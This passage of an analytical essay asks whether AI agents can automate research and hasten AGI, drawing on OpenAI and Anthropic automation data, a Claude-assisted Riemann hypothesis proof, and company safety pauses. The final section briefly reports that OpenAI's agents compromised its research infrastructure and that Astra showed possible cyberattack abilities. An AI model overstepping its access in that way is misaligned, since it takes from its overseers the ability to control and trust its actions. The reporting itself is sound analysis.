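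Besides handling longer tasks, an independent researcher must choose which questions are worth pursuing. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output in all six had grown since January, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the total.

### Would automated research speed up discovery?

If breakthroughs come once every five years on average, the chance of getting three within five years is 8 per cent. If automation doubled the rate, the chance would rise to 32 per cent, and if it quadrupled the rate, to 76 per cent. So if AGI requires several discoveries, its timing depends partly on whether AI helps to make them.

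A large speed-up in some parts of research may have a much smaller effect on the whole. Suppose a project spends 60 days on writing code, running experiments and analysing them, and 40 days on choosing ideas and waiting for computing power. Agents that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the project from 100 days to 46, making it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI likewise expects the least automatable tasks in its own work to become the bottleneck and computing power to matter more.

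Faster research could also lead to further speedups, since better systems would do better research on their successors. Whether research keeps speeding up depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose the first doubling of the systems' research ability takes 12 months, and each further doubling needs one and a half times as much work as the last. Because the systems would be twice as able after each doubling, they would finish the second in nine months and the third in less than seven. If each doubling needed three times as much work, the second would take 18 months and the third 27, so progress would slow down.

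A shortage of chips could turn the first case into the second. If systems with twice the ability did only 1.4 times as much research because their experiments had to wait for hardware, the second doubling would take almost 13 months, even with the milder increase in difficulty. The outcome depends heavily on quantities that nobody knows well, so confident forecasts of either explosive growth or none deserve distrust.

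Critics of LLMs can object that a system that lacks an ability may be bad at discovering how to produce it. If LLMs cannot generalise to unfamiliar problems or build on months of earlier work, agents will speed up improvements to current methods, but people will still have to discover how to produce those abilities.

The objection is serious but not decisive. An agent that cannot learn continually could still test a thousand proposed methods for continual learning if it could score each one, just as engineers who could not fly built aeroplanes. It would need proposals worth testing and a score that reflected the ability people want, and people could supply both for some time. The objection is therefore stronger against a fully autonomous researcher than against one that works with people.

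### Who leads the work at Anthropic, and a test by outsiders

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

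The rise is remarkable for six months, even if the ratings are too generous. But Claude may be leading the quarter of the work that was easiest to hand over. If that work took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The rising share is good evidence that automation is spreading, but much weaker evidence that it now extends to choosing research ideas.

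In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected the results in both of the study's cases. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

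The study covers only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Astra is also stronger than either model in the study. Still, the pattern matches METR's November finding that models could not design useful new tests of AI. Agents seem good at carrying out research but much worse at judging what would make it worthwhile.

### Did the Riemann proof need a new idea?

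Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can contribute ideas of its own. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, built on work by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if every point of interest is a zero repeated 50 times, there are at most 20 such points. Stepanov's argument uses calculus to handle the repetition, a technique that does not work for whole numbers.

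In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he found a substitute for the calculus, a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a length of √X, so a count up to a million would need a chain of 1,000. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a statement in which Alpöge says he guided the pair to the right setting and Claude then made tens of contributions of this kind. Alpöge also admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

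Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The work was divided similarly in a November result on the Standard Model of particle physics. VentureBeat reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and Astra led the detailed proof.

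An earlier attempt suggests that the person guiding Claude mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked, though it produced a smaller result. But Alpöge's own timeline starts with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so he and Claude had something new to build on. Almost all the evidence for who did what in the following six weeks comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic.

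The proof rests on much firmer evidence. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that reviewers compiled all 175,187 files and found no additional unproven assumptions. They also ran the reasoning through several independent checking programs, in case one had a bug that the others didn't. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem stated in a file, but not that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis, so the reviewers checked that separately. By contrast, VentureBeat notes that when Anthropic released a proof about another famous problem that month, only AI readers had judged whether the formal statements matched the mathematical claims.

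The proof's length is a poor guide to its depth. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted on 23 November that this was a joke and that much of the code was unnecessary. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, soon cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version with several programs and found no errors.

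Experts were slower to say whether the proof contains new ideas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement used many things people had already toyed with, but at first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much relied on existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, said mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was.

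In March, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Rubinstein has since outlined the argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says link the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way. That looks like Tao's second possibility. But as of 1 December, nobody had completed an independent human review of the readable accounts, which AI had helped to write.

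In October Tao had also said that the hypothesis needed something beyond current AI, and suggested 2050. The proof came 35 days later. Either the problem required less than he thought, or current AI was more capable than he thought. In either case, people should be cautious about claiming that an idea is beyond AI, especially since Tao knows the subject far better than most people who make such claims about AGI.

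A rival proof suggests that AI may have contributed mainly speed. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof on the same day as Alpöge, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo said it was not fit to submit. If his approach succeeds, one person could have solved the problem unaided, but would have taken far longer than the six weeks Alpöge and Claude took. The speed would still matter a great deal for a timetable, because a discovery made in weeks instead of years is useful even if a person could have made it.

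### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

According to The Free Press Journal (2026), Hassabis has proposed a harder test of originality. A developer would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Much of what Einstein needed already existed. Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory allowed. Einstein had realised that a person in free fall does not feel gravity. He still had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, and find equations for it that agreed with observation.

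Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas a system in 1911 would have to decide that gravity needed a new theory, choose what the theory should explain, and recognise the right one. Einstein's test therefore includes deciding what to work on, which agents at OpenAI hardly do. The answer can also be partly checked, because an inventor could not easily fake a theory that gives the correct shift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century.

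The test would be difficult to run fairly. The surviving text from before 1912 is a tiny fraction of what LLMs now train on, so a model might fail because it had too little data, not because it lacked originality. The developer would also have to remove later footnotes and misdated documents. And the people running the test know the answer, so their question could reveal it. Asking for a theory in which space is curved would give away the main idea, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would be a large hint.

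Passing the test would be very strong evidence that AI can make the kind of discovery critics say AGI needs. Failing it would be weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because some of the missing discoveries may involve problems that are easier to define. For example, researchers can already describe continual learning and measure it to some extent, so it is a less precisely defined problem than the Riemann hypothesis but a better defined one than the problem general relativity solved.

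### When a company chooses to slow down

Security and safety pauses could also make OpenAI miss its March 2028 target, even if it meets no technical barrier. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it further restricted work on Astra because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyberattack abilities.

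In the week after that, the computing power OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. Other models received 17.2 per cent more, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall, so restricting one model moved most of the research to others. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

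Pachocki, who helped announce the 2028 target, now hopes the whole industry will slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for companies to do so voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If the industry does slow down, missing the target will be weak evidence about what was technically possible.

Outsiders can often tell a chosen delay from a barrier by looking at what came before it. OpenAI restricted Astra in August because the model seemed too capable, whereas a company facing a barrier keeps spending on an ability that does not improve. A two-week pause might delay work by a month, including the time teams need to rebuild their tools, but it can't explain a date that slips by a year. If a laboratory that did not pause acquires the ability, the paused one could probably have done so as well. A barrier is the better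 explanation if every laboratory is still trying and all of them fail at the same point.

A company that misses its date because it has run into a barrier may say it delayed out of caution, since that sounds better to investors. Independent evaluators could check that claim if they tested the system before the pause and published what it could do. Otherwise, people would have to rely on the company's explanation.

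Some delays will be both chosen and technical. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. If it chooses to wait until it knows how, the length of the wait will depend on a discovery in safety research, the timing of which may be as hard to predict as that of any other discovery.
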